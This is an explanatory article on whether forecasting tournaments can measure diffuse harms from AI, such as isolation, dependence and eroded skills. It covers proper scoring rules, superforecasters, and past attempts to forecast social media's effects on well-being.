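# Can forecasting tournaments handle diffuse psychological and social harms from AI?

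## What is a forecasting tournament, and why are some AI harms hard for it?

In a forecasting tournament, many people give numerical predictions on the same questions, and organizers score each person against what happens. The best-known series began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started asking volunteers questions about world politics. It posed about 100 to 150 questions a year, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), and paid participants $150 regardless of accuracy. Good forecasters earned a place on a leaderboard. Researchers have since applied the method to AI, notably in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025.

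Forecasting tournaments suit questions that will have a clear answer on a known date. Many worries about AI don't resolve this way, because people may be harmed without any event that a newspaper could report. For example, someone may talk to a chatbot instead of friends, rely on it for every decision, or lose a skill through disuse. Whether tournaments can help with such harms depends largely on how the questions are written and scored.

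### From question to score

Suppose an organizer wants to know whether a single cyberattack will cause more than $1 billion in losses before 1 January 2028. The organizer first writes resolution criteria, the rules for settling the question. These cover whose loss estimate counts, whether the total includes ransom payments, and what to do if the estimate comes out late.

A question resolves according to its written rules, which may not match what people wanted to know, so good forecasters study those rules closely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained how he estimated the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, waits at least two years after publication before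 it accepts a solution, so Mayland lowered his forecast to 2%, almost regardless of how good AI might become at mathematics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI did solve one of the problems in 2026, and that top forecasters had given this a 5% chance that summer. Under the two-year rule, the 2027 question can still resolve as "no".

Each participant then gives a probability, often with written reasons. Organizers usually combine the probabilities by taking their median or mean. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters, scored the median forecast of 39 people with strong forecasting records. They worked alone for about half of a nine-day exercise, then read and discussed one another's reasoning.

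On the closing date, the organizer resolves the question by checking the named source. If the source has stopped publishing, or the wording turns out to be ambiguous, the organizer annuls the question and nobody gets a score. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, at about 8%. One question in their own set failed because a US government shutdown halted data collection.

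The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives the cyberattack a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Some tournaments double these scores or reverse their sign, but forecasters still rank in the same order.

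Now take a forecaster who privately believes that the chance is 70% and wonders what to say in public.

| Stated probability | Score if the attack happens | Score if it does not | Average score, given a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

An honest forecast gives the best, meaning lowest, average score. If the forecaster believes the probability is b and states p, the expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which simplifies to b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals b. A scoring formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking formulas lack the property. For example, if the organizer used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, a forecaster who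 believed the probability was 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for falsely saying 100%.

Organizers also combine forecasts because the score squares errors. If two people say 60% and 90% and the attack happens, their scores average 0.085, while their mean forecast of 75% gets a better score of 0.0625. A badly chosen prize can still weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) draws on years of football tournaments in the mathematics department at York and warns against paying only the winner, because a contestant in second place near the end then does better by gambling on extreme forecasts.

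Many questions are about quantities, and forecasters answer them with percentiles. A forecaster's 25th percentile is the value they think the result has a one-in-four chance of falling below. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, the typical expert's 25th percentile for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030 was 9%, and the 50th percentile was 18%. This means a 75% chance that the share is at least 9% and an even chance that it is at least 18%. Proper scores exist for percentiles too. For a 25th percentile, one such rule makes the penalty per unit of error three times as large when the result lands below the forecast as when it lands above, so forecasters can expect their best score by giving their true 25th percentile.

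### Luck, skill and superforecasters

A 70% forecast can be good even if the event doesn't happen, because three in ten such events shouldn't happen and each question resolves only once. MacKay calculates how slowly more questions make it possible to tell skill from luck. On questions whose true probability is 50%, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off still beats a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400.

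The problem is worse when there are many contestants. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in true accuracy. The best contestants gave nearly identical answers and so got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many weaker ones scored higher by luck. Aldous assumed that contestants err independently, but people who read the same news do not, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real tournaments.

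Some people do seem to have lasting forecasting skill. A superforecaster has a documented record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments; the term originally referred to the top 2% of forecasters in a given year of the IARPA contest. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. But that record comes from many geopolitical questions that had answers.

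AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the comparison rests on human forecasts from 2024. In a more direct contest, ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

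Forecasts that used to take weeks and thousands of dollars are therefore becoming faster and cheaper to produce. They still need questions that will eventually get a trustworthy answer. AI can write those too, and Bosse and colleagues used it to produce 1,499 of them, largely from news articles and company forecasts. The questions cover twelve topics, including court cases and hurricanes, but not psychological well-being.

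### Diffuse harm

The cyberattack question works because an attack has a date, a victim and a financial cost. Suppose instead that AI companions make a small share of the population somewhat lonelier over ten years. Nobody could say what day the harm began, and changes in housing, work and family life over the same decade might also raise or lower loneliness. Such a harm is diffuse, meaning it is small or gradual for most of those affected, spread over many people, and not marked by any single event.

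*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would pass them all. Yet over many sessions, the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation. A passage from *Beyond the Individual*, reproduced in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), contrasts this kind of harm at the level of society with a massive oil leak, which people can see and measure.

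Li and colleagues don't treat difficulty in detecting a harm as evidence that it is absent, or heavy use of AI as evidence that it is present.

Researchers usually report effects on well-being in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. This lets them compare results from questionnaires with different scales. If loneliness scores on a ten-point scale have an SD of 2, a rise of 0.1 points equals 0.05 SD. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.2 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile of the original population to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.05 SD would move them only to about the 52nd.

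A change of 0.05 SD is tiny for an individual but can matter across a population. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 20% of adults are above some threshold for serious loneliness, that share would rise to about 21.4% if everyone's score rose by 0.05 SD. In a country of 200 million adults, that is nearly three million more people above the threshold.

### Isolation, dependence and eroded skills

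Isolation here means losing contact with other people, as when someone talks to an AI companion every evening and gradually stops calling friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced human interaction. This finding doesn't show to what extent people turn to companions because they are already lonely.

There is also evidence that AI companions can help. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion temporarily eased loneliness, particularly when users felt heard, as well as research suggesting that longer use can deepen the disconnection that brought people to the companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day randomized trial with 183 participants that compared daily chatbot use with word games and found no overall effect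 on loneliness or relationships. Random assignment makes the trial better evidence about cause than a survey of existing users, but three weeks is short for studying a harm that supposedly takes years to develop.

Dependence means that a person cannot comfortably do without the system, or keeps returning to it despite the harm. An example is a student who consults a chatbot late into every night, sleeps badly, resolves to stop and does not. In *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard note that the main diagnostic manuals do not list AI addiction as a disorder and that nobody has good data on how common it is. They describe a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users in which those who spent more time with the system were lonelier, socialized less and showed more emotional dependence. But structured mental health programs that use chatbots have reduced anxiety, and some people find comfort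 in a companion that is always available. In the 21-day trial, word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies with findings in both directions and concludes that the effect appears to vary with the user, the design of the chatbot and the pattern of use.

Eroded skills are abilities that weaken because AI does the work. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the process as gradual and partial, like the weakening of an unused muscle. The clearest example comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In colonoscopies they performed without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the tool entered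 routine practice to 22.4% afterward. The study compared two three-month periods without random assignment, so a different mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same thing. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is compatible with a modest loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as in the Polish study.

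The same tool can help patients. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. A hospital might accept some erosion of skill in return, provided the system never goes down. AI can also have benefits outside medicine. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, point to systems that strengthen critical thinking by prompting users to question claims before they accept them.

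### What stands in the way of a forecast

Before anyone can forecast a harm, someone has to define it. "Isolation" might mean having few friends, spending little time with others or feeling lonely, and one of these can rise while another falls. Loss of skill is unusually easy to measure in colonoscopy, because clinics already record detection rates. Few other skills have a comparable measure, and dependence on AI has no agreed diagnosis.

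The change then has to be large enough for a survey to detect. To detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations between two survey waves at the usual levels of significance and power, researchers need roughly 6,300 randomly chosen people in each wave. A smaller survey may well miss a change that leaves millions of people worse off, or show a rise that is only noise.

Even if a harm visibly increased, someone would still have to establish whether AI caused it. Li and colleagues observe that when a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as people being worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so no source can simply report the number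 that would settle the question.

Questions about these harms also take years to resolve. A question about loneliness in 2036 gives forecasters only one outcome after a decade, and it takes hundreds of outcomes to show skill. Asking about each year in between provides much less evidence than ten independent questions would, because the yearly results all follow the same slow trend. By 2036, the AI systems that prompted the question will probably have been out of use for years. Some researchers propose scoring forecasters against other people's answers until the outcome is known.

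## What attempts have been made to forecast social media's effects?

Long before AI companions existed, people worried that social media would isolate its users, make them dependent on it and weaken their ability to concentrate. Some of their predictions are now old enough to check, but few are precise enough. They range from surveys in which experts picked the likelier of two futures to bets that specify a statistic and a year.

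### Expert canvassings, 2010 to 2018

Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and Elon University have surveyed experts about the future of the internet since 2004. They invite people they consider knowledgeable, who may share the survey link with others, so the respondents are not a random sample of any population.

For *The future of social relations*, Anderson and Rainie (2010) asked 895 people in the winter of 2009–10 to imagine looking back from 2020 on their friendships, marriages and other relationships. Respondents chose between a statement that the internet had mostly been a positive force on their social world and would become more so, and one that it had mostly been a negative force and would become more so. Of the respondents, 85% chose the positive statement and 14% the negative one. The 371 who had regularly taken part in earlier rounds of the survey answered almost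 identically.

Nobody could score these answers, because each respondent was predicting their own future opinion of their own life. Pew would have had to find the same people again in 2020, and even then it would have learned only whether they had changed their minds. Someone who had lost friends over the ten years might not blame the internet, or might blame it wrongly. The format also hid how confident people were, because someone who was 51% sure ticked the same box as someone who was 99% sure. Many wrote that both outcomes were likely to some degree.

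Anderson and Rainie, who organized the survey, wrote that they wanted to provoke written explanations and that the survey was "not meant to imply any type of futures forecast". They also pointed out that technology experts are inclined to see the good in online communication.

The next round, in 2011, covered harms closer to those that people now fear from AI. It asked 1,021 people to choose between two scenarios for how teenagers and young adults who were always online would turn out by 2020. In the hopeful scenario, they would multitask without notable cognitive shortcomings and be better at finding answers to deep questions. In the bleak one, they would retain little information, lack deep-thinking and face-to-face social skills, and depend on their devices in unhealthy ways. *Millennials will benefit and suffer due to their hyperconnected lives* (Anderson and Rainie, 2012) reports that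 55% chose the hopeful scenario and 42% the bleak one.

Each scenario combined so many claims that neither was likely to come wholly true. If young people in 2020 were better at searching for information but worse at conversation, an organizer could not have decided which scenario was correct. Both scenarios also assumed that the brains of the young would be "wired" differently from those of people over 35. Some respondents rejected that assumption in their comments, but they had no answer option for rejecting it.

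Many who chose the hopeful scenario admitted that it was more their hope than their best guess, and Anderson and Rainie thought the true split was probably closer to 50–50. A proper scoring rule is designed to discourage people from reporting their hopes as forecasts, but respondents who will never be scored lose nothing by doing so.

In the winter of 2017–18, after public opinion about technology companies had soured, Pew Research Center and Elon University invited nearly 10,000 people to predict how changes in digital life would affect people's physical and mental well-being over the next decade. At least one question was answered by 1,150 of them. According to Pew's *The Future of Well-Being in a Tech-Saturated World* (2018), 47% expected more help than harm, 32% expected more harm than help, and 21% expected little change.

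These three options overlap. Two concern what digital life does to people, while the other, little change, concerns how people are doing overall. If phones make people more anxious over the decade but better medical care makes up for it, digital life will have done harm and well-being will have barely changed, so two groups of respondents could both say they were right. The decade ends around the start of 2028, but Pew named no measure of well-being, so no new statistic will show which respondents were right.

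A different group of volunteers answered a different question in each of the three rounds, and the last round added a third option. The fall in the share of optimists from 85% to 55% to 47% therefore doesn't measure growing pessimism.

The written comments are more useful than the percentages because some contain predictions that an organizer could have turned into tournament questions. David Rosenthal, a retired chief scientist of a Stanford program, expected a handful of powerful companies to consume more and more of people's available attention. A tournament could have asked how many hours a day the average American would spend on those companies' products in 2025. The writer Nicholas Carr cited research linking heavy phone and internet use to weaker problem-solving, memory and empathy, and to more anxiety, but he accepted that being connected had helped people who were previously isolated.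 Pew Research Center also quoted Daniel Weitzner of MIT, who called the internet "the ultimate connection machine" and expected people to keep finding fulfillment in the relationships it made possible. Carr and Weitzner could therefore have agreed on much of what would happen and still chosen different answers in the survey.

### The World Wellbeing Panel

In October 2025 the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of academics who specialize in well-being, asked its members whether they agreed that social media and mobile phones reduce attention span, "resulting in major long-run negative wellbeing effects". Of 26 members, 18 agreed or completely agreed, seven were neutral and one completely disagreed (Grimes, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2025, *Social media and youth*). On a second statement, that children urgently need restrictions on phones and social media, 16 agreed, five were neutral and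 five disagreed.

These respondents knew the research better than most of Pew's, but they had the same trouble with the wording. The first statement combines a claim about attention with one about well-being, and members accepted the claim about attention more readily. The economist Mariano Rojas agreed that phones shorten attention spans but marked himself neutral because he thought the evidence on long-run well-being was too thin. The psychologist Mohsen Joshanloo, the only member who completely disagreed, doubted that the effect existed and added that a shorter memory span might not matter much in a world full of devices. Nobody specified how large a "major" effect would be or how many years count as the long run.

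Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, objected to the whole exercise. She called the evidence for major long-run effects extremely poor and wrote that "expert judgment is being influenced by their values more than facts".

The published answers allow a weak test of her objection. Of the 18 members who agreed that phones do long-run harm, 13 also wanted urgent restrictions, compared with three of the eight who did not agree. Opinions about harm and policy thus tended to go together. This could be because a dislike of phones drove both, or because members judged the evidence first and based their policy views on it. Five members who agreed about the harm did not endorse urgent restrictions, which suggests that at least some of them judged the two questions separately.

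Scoring could help here if the question named a measure and a date, because a member who let their values inflate an estimate would get a worse score when the data came in. Mark Wooden, who directs Australia's main household panel survey, doubted that any research had yet shown a causal effect on long-run well-being across the population, but he expected this to change as the generation that grew up with phones gets older.

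Other members didn't want to wait. Chris Barrington-Leigh, an economist at McGill University, argued that governments should slow the spread of a technology once there is good reason to think the damage may be large, without demanding perfect trials first. That argument depends on the probability of serious damage, which the panel's five answer options, from "completely agree" to "completely disagree", don't measure.

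### Forecasting the results of experiments

A forecast is much easier to score when it is about an experiment already under way. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, researchers describe a study before its results are known and invite others to predict them.

One such survey was about a course in digital habits for college students in India. Joshi, Kaur and Song (2024), in *Evaluating a Digital Empowerment Curriculum for College Students in India*, invited forecasts until 31 March 2025, five months after the course was due to end. The trial tests whether the course affects how much students use social media, as well as their mental health, sleep, concentration, academic results and ability to spot misinformation.

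*Digital Empowerment for Youth* (Joshi, Kaur and Song, 2024), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to enroll 6,000 students in 100 groups of classmates and randomly assign half of the groups to a three-session course. The sessions cover social media's effects on well-being, self-control problems, and tools such as commitment devices, which let people restrict their own screen time in advance. Some students receive a condensed version by text message, with or without the classroom course, so the researchers can compare the two.

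People who log in to the platform can compare their forecasts with the results once the researchers report them. The registry entry listed no results at its last update, in October 2025, so nobody could score the forecasts yet.

Even with random assignment, it may be hard to tell from the result how harmful social media is. If students' mental health doesn't improve, social media may have been doing them little harm, or the course may have failed to change their habits. The researchers also measure social media use, which should help them tell these explanations apart. Few other studies on the platform are as closely related to social media's effects. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *SSPP Archive* lists well over a hundred surveys, on topics from cash transfers to tax evasion, and only a few have titles that mention phones or social media.

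Dean Eckles, a researcher who had previously worked for Facebook, made numerical predictions about several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram and was able to compare them with the results. The experiments changed what users saw in their feeds, for example by showing posts in chronological order or removing posts that other people had reshared. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, Eckles (2023) describes attending a workshop where scientists presented the design of the experiments without revealing what they had found. He posted his predictions online before he saw the papers.

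His largest error concerned behavior. Eckles expected a chronological feed to reduce time spent on Facebook by 8%, but the reduction was 21%. He suspects that the effect grew over the months of the experiment because users who logged in less also posted less, so they received fewer likes and comments and had even less reason to log in. If he is right, he underestimated the change, despite his inside knowledge of the company, because it reinforced itself. Forecasters could similarly underestimate harms from AI that build up through habit.

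Eckles did better on outcomes that the researchers measured by survey, such as political polarization and knowledge of the news. But this test was less demanding than it sounds, because he predicted effects of 0.02 standard deviations or smaller, and the margins of error were mostly at least that large, even in these enormous experiments. For one outcome he predicted a change of −0.02, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.031 to 0.013. That range includes both his forecast and zero, so the experiment couldn't distinguish his forecast from a prediction of no effect. He didn't forecast any measure of well-being, but effects on well-being can be just as small.

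### Five bets on teenage life in 2036

The most precise long-range forecasts in this area are in Education Next's *Five Friendly Bets on Teen Life in 2036* (2026). Sean Geraghty and Mike Goldstein, two friends who run a nonprofit that studies what American teenagers do between 3 p.m. and 3 a.m., chose five indicators, named a source for each, and predicted where each indicator would stand in ten years.

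| Indicator | Data source | Recent level | Geraghty, for 2036 | Goldstein, for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 13–17 with at least four hours of recreational screen time on most weekdays, as reported by parents | National Survey of Children's Health | About 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Ages 16–19 who have a job or are looking for one | Bureau of Labor Statistics | About 35% | 35% | 25% |
| 12th graders who usually sleep at least seven hours | Monitoring the Future, a survey of students | Under 50% | 50% | 40% |
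| Time that ages 15–19 spend with friends | American Time Use Survey | About 50 minutes a day (both men's forecast for 2026) | 80 minutes | 120 minutes |
| High school students who felt sad or hopeless for at least two weeks in the past year | Youth Risk Behavior Survey, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | About 40% | 32% | 40% |

These bets improve on the Pew questions because in 2036 anyone will be able to look up the statistics and see which man came closer. Geraghty and Goldstein still left open some details that a tournament organizer would want to settle. For instance, the CDC normally runs its survey in odd-numbered years, so there may be no figure for 2036. Both men also distrust the latest number for time with friends, which shows a sudden recovery in 2025. It comes from only 188 teenagers, in a year when a government shutdown interrupted the survey.

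Geraghty and Goldstein gave single numbers without probabilities or ranges, so the bets don't show how confident either man is. If the closer number wins, someone can also win a bet despite getting the direction of change wrong. Both men expect teenagers to spend more time with their friends. If the average stayed at 50 minutes, Geraghty would miss by 30 minutes and Goldstein by 70, so Geraghty would win even though the rebound he predicted hadn't happened.

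The statistics will show what happened to teenagers but not why. For example, both men expect screen time to fall. They say this may happen because parents and policymakers give teenagers better things to do, or because teenagers move from phones to AI devices without screens. In the second case, the official figure would fall even though teenagers spent as much time as ever with technology.

The forecasts of sadness raise the same problem. Goldstein expects no improvement, partly because he thinks white-collar parents will lose their jobs to AI and pass their distress on to their children. If the figure is still 40% in 2036, he will win even if no parent has lost a job to AI. Geraghty expects an improvement, partly because he thinks teenagers will sleep more and see more of their friends. But he also expects them to become less inclined to treat ordinary distress as an illness, so he thinks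 part of the improvement could come from a change in how they describe their feelings.

Several bets taken together give slightly better evidence about causes than one bet alone. Geraghty thinks less screen time will improve teenagers' sleep, and that better sleep will lift their mood. If screen time falls as he predicts but sleep and mood don't improve, his explanation will look weaker. If all three improve, it will look stronger, though something else, such as less pressure at school, could have improved them all. Goldstein likewise expects a large rebound in time with friends, partly because he expects fewer teenagers to have jobs, so those two bets will test his reasoning as well as his forecasts.

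### Phone bans and Australia's age limit

Geraghty and Goldstein made a private wager. Public tournaments would attract more forecasters and score them properly, but scored questions about phone bans, social media age limits or teenage depression are hard to find, at least on Metaculus. This is a little surprising, because governments and schools have in effect been running large experiments.

In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) studied American schools that made students lock their phones in pouches. In the first year, disciplinary incidents rose and students' well-being fell. In later years, the disciplinary problems faded and the effect on well-being became positive. Average effects on test scores were close to zero throughout, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools.

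If a tournament had asked beforehand whether the pouches would improve students' well-being, the correct answer would have been no if the question closed after one year and yes if it closed a few years later. An organizer who wanted a quick result might have rewarded the wrong forecasters and given schools a misleading reason to drop the policy.

Australia has banned social media accounts for children under 16. In August, Carson and Stone (2026) wrote in *Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents* that the law was heading for its first major test in the country's High Court, and that it may be more popular than the evidence of its effectiveness warrants. A tournament organizer could easily ask forecasters whether the court will uphold the law, since the ruling will be dated and public. Parents presumably care more about whether their children will be happier. To ask about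 that, the organizer would have to choose a survey and a year, and find a way to estimate how Australian children would have fared without the law.

### Three questions for 2010

Three questions show what a proper tournament could have achieved if it had opened in January 2010, while Pew and Elon were collecting answers about social relations.

The organizer might have asked how the share of high school students who report persistent sadness or hopelessness would change between the CDC's 2009 and 2023 surveys. It rose a great deal, to around 40%, but figures that Geraghty and Goldstein compiled for Education Next show that it held roughly steady from 1999 through 2015 before climbing sharply. For the first five years of the tournament, forecasters who expected no change would have scored better on any interim questions than those who predicted a steep rise. An organizer who used those early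 scores to decide whom to trust would have chosen the wrong forecasters just before the share began to climb.

To learn about isolation, the organizer could have asked whether teenagers would spend less time with their friends in 2020 than in 2010. This would have quantified the worry of some of Pew's respondents that time online would replace time face to face. The American Time Use Survey shows a steep fall in time with friends over about twenty years, so they would have been right about the direction. But Covid kept teenagers at home in 2020, which would have exaggerated the decline for reasons unrelated to the internet. A closing date one year earlier would have made the question much more informative. Even then, the answer would have covered only time spent together in person, and teenagers who text or play games with friends are not necessarily isolated.

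Neither of these questions concerns causes, so the organizer might have added one that does, to be annulled if nobody ran the necessary experiment. For example, if researchers randomly assign thousands of Facebook users to leave the site for at least a month by the end of 2020, how much will their mood improve? Researchers did run such an experiment before the 2020 US election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2025) reports that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. Even a forecast of a "small" effect, 0.2 standard deviations, would have been more than three times too high.

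That forecaster would have had to wait until 2025 for the published answer. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, but nobody could have asked about it in January 2010 because Instagram launched that October. Anyone writing forecasting questions about AI today has the same problem, since the product that matters most in ten years may not exist yet.

The experiment also leaves out much of what people wanted to know about teenagers. It paid individual adults to leave a platform while their friends stayed, so it can't show what happens to a 14-year-old whose whole class is online. Allcott and colleagues note that young people's mood fell by 0.37 standard deviations from 2008 to 2022, but that was measured on a different index, so dividing the experiment's effect by this decline wouldn't give social media's share of it. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Candice Odgers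 agree that young people's mental health got worse but disagree about the cause, and perfect forecasts on all three questions in 2010 would not settle their disagreement.

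## How accurate are forecasts of well-being and other slow social trends?

In 2020, social scientists ran a tournament similar to the hypothetical 2010 one. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes how teams of scientists predicted twelve monthly statistics about the United States. Three concerned well-being, so the project was an unusually direct test of whether experts can predict changes in how a population feels.

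### Twelve statistics, two tournaments

The first tournament opened in spring 2020 with 86 teams. The organizers gave every team the same figures, covering January 2017 to March 2020, and asked for a prediction for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Teams could choose which statistics to forecast, and they submitted 359 sets of monthly predictions in all.

The well-being statistics were life satisfaction, positive feeling and negative feeling. Three others were political: support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and polarization, meaning the gap in presidential approval between the two parties' voters. The remaining six measured bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and the tendency to associate men with careers and women with family. Each bias had two statistics, one based on what people said about themselves (explicit bias) and one on how quickly they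 sorted words and faces on a computer (implicit bias).

In the fall of 2020, the organizers released six more months of data and held a second tournament, covering November 2020 to April 2021. The original teams could revise their forecasts and new teams could join; 120 teams took part. The organizers announced winners and rankings but paid no prizes for accuracy.

No American poll measured well-being every month over the whole period, so the organizers estimated it from Twitter. A computer model gauged positive and negative feeling from the words in people's posts. It used the topics they discussed to predict how they would rate their lives from 0 to 10. The Forecasting Collaborative cites research in which such estimates closely followed national polls. A team could still lose points because people had changed what they posted about, even if their satisfaction had stayed the same.

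A forecast can look impressive if it isn't compared with a simple alternative, so the organizers set up several. They recruited 802 members of the public online, showed them the same past data, and averaged their predictions. They also used three simple statistical methods that use only past data. The historical mean assumes that future months will resemble past ones. The random walk starts from the latest figure and adds changes drawn at random from the past. Linear regression fits a straight line to a stretch of past data and extends it.

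### Measuring the error

The twelve statistics use different units, so the organizers used the mean absolute scaled error to compare, for example, an error in life satisfaction with an error in support for Republicans. This score divides a forecaster's average error by the statistic's average month-to-month change in the past.

Suppose life satisfaction over five months was 6.0, 6.1, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.2. The monthly changes, ignoring direction, were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. A team then predicts 6.2 for each of the next three months, and the actual figures are 6.4, 6.5 and 6.3. Its errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. The scaled error is 0.2 divided by 0.1, or 2.

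A score of 1 means that the forecaster's errors were as large as the errors that would have come, in the past, from guessing each month that the next figure would equal the current one. Lower scores are better. Those guesses were for only one month ahead, while the teams had to forecast up to twelve months ahead, so a score somewhat above 1 is not a bad result. The median score in a large earlier competition, with 100,000 data series from many fields, was 1.76.

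In the first tournament, the scientists' average score was worse than 1.76 for seven of the twelve statistics. They beat all three statistical methods on only one, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second tournament, they beat all three on five, all measures of racial or gender bias, but extending a straight line predicted polarization with about half the scientists' error.

The Forecasting Collaborative set a strict test, requiring teams to beat all three methods, so that they would be less likely to pass by luck. Compared with the average of the three methods instead, the scientists did better on three statistics in the first tournament and seven of the twelve in the second. Across those twelve, the simple methods' errors were about 1.4 times as large as the scientists'. The Forecasting Collaborative calls this difference small, but cutting forecast errors by nearly a third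 would be useful to a government.

### Life satisfaction and feelings

The scientists never beat all three methods on a well-being statistic. Otherwise their results varied a good deal from one such statistic to another.

| Statistic | Scientists' scaled error, first tournament | Scientists' scaled error, second tournament | Compared with the public, first tournament | Compared with the average of the three methods, second tournament |
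|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 3.69 | 2.20 | Better | Better |
| Positive feeling | 1.22 | 0.83 | No clear difference | Better |
| Negative feeling | 3.75 | 2.72 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Life satisfaction was the only one of the twelve trends for which the Forecasting Collaborative found substantial evidence that scientists were more accurate than the public. On average, the scientists predicted lower satisfaction than the Twitter data later showed. Their forecasts look close to the truth when plotted on the ten-point scale, but their scaled error was high. This may be because life satisfaction had barely moved from month to month before the pandemic, which would make even a small miss several times the usual monthly change.

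Positive feeling was among the easiest statistics to forecast and negative feeling among the hardest, although both were measured from the same posts on one website. On average, the teams underestimated how much negative feeling people would express. This is discouraging for forecasting harm, since loneliness and distress are presumably more like negative feeling than positive feeling, but it is only one result from an unusual year.

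### What the better teams did

About half of the forecasts used statistical analysis of past data, while most of the rest came from intuition or theory alone. Teams that used the data were more accurate in both tournaments. In the first, teams that relied on theory or intuition did no better than the public. In the second, using data significantly improved forecasts of life satisfaction in particular.

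Simple statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams also did better if a member had published research on the topic, had taken part in an earlier forecasting tournament, or came from a different discipline than the others. A team's confidence made no difference to its accuracy.

These advantages were small. Experience in earlier tournaments, one of the most useful characteristics, explained about 1% of the variation in accuracy, and choosing an easier statistic to forecast mattered far more. Teams that revised their first forecasts were also no more accurate in the second tournament than teams that had just joined.

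Teams did show some lasting skill. For eleven of the twelve statistics, those that did well in the first tournament tended to do well in the second. But only one of the first tournament's winners won again, so an organizer would have gained little by listening only to previous winners. Even the top five teams for each statistic had more error than a straight-line forecast about half of the time.

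### Was the pandemic an unfair test?

The first tournament covered the first year of a pandemic, while social scientists developed most of their theories in calmer times. Several of the statistics moved in unusual ways soon after the forecasts were due. Concluding much from such a year might seem unfair.

The pattern of errors supports this objection. Forecasts are usually less accurate for more distant dates. In the first tournament, however, the average scaled error fell from 3.16 in the first six months to 2.59 in the last six. Many teams had predicted figures close to the latest data they had seen. Society then changed abruptly and later moved partway back toward its old state, so their forecasts for the later months were more accurate.

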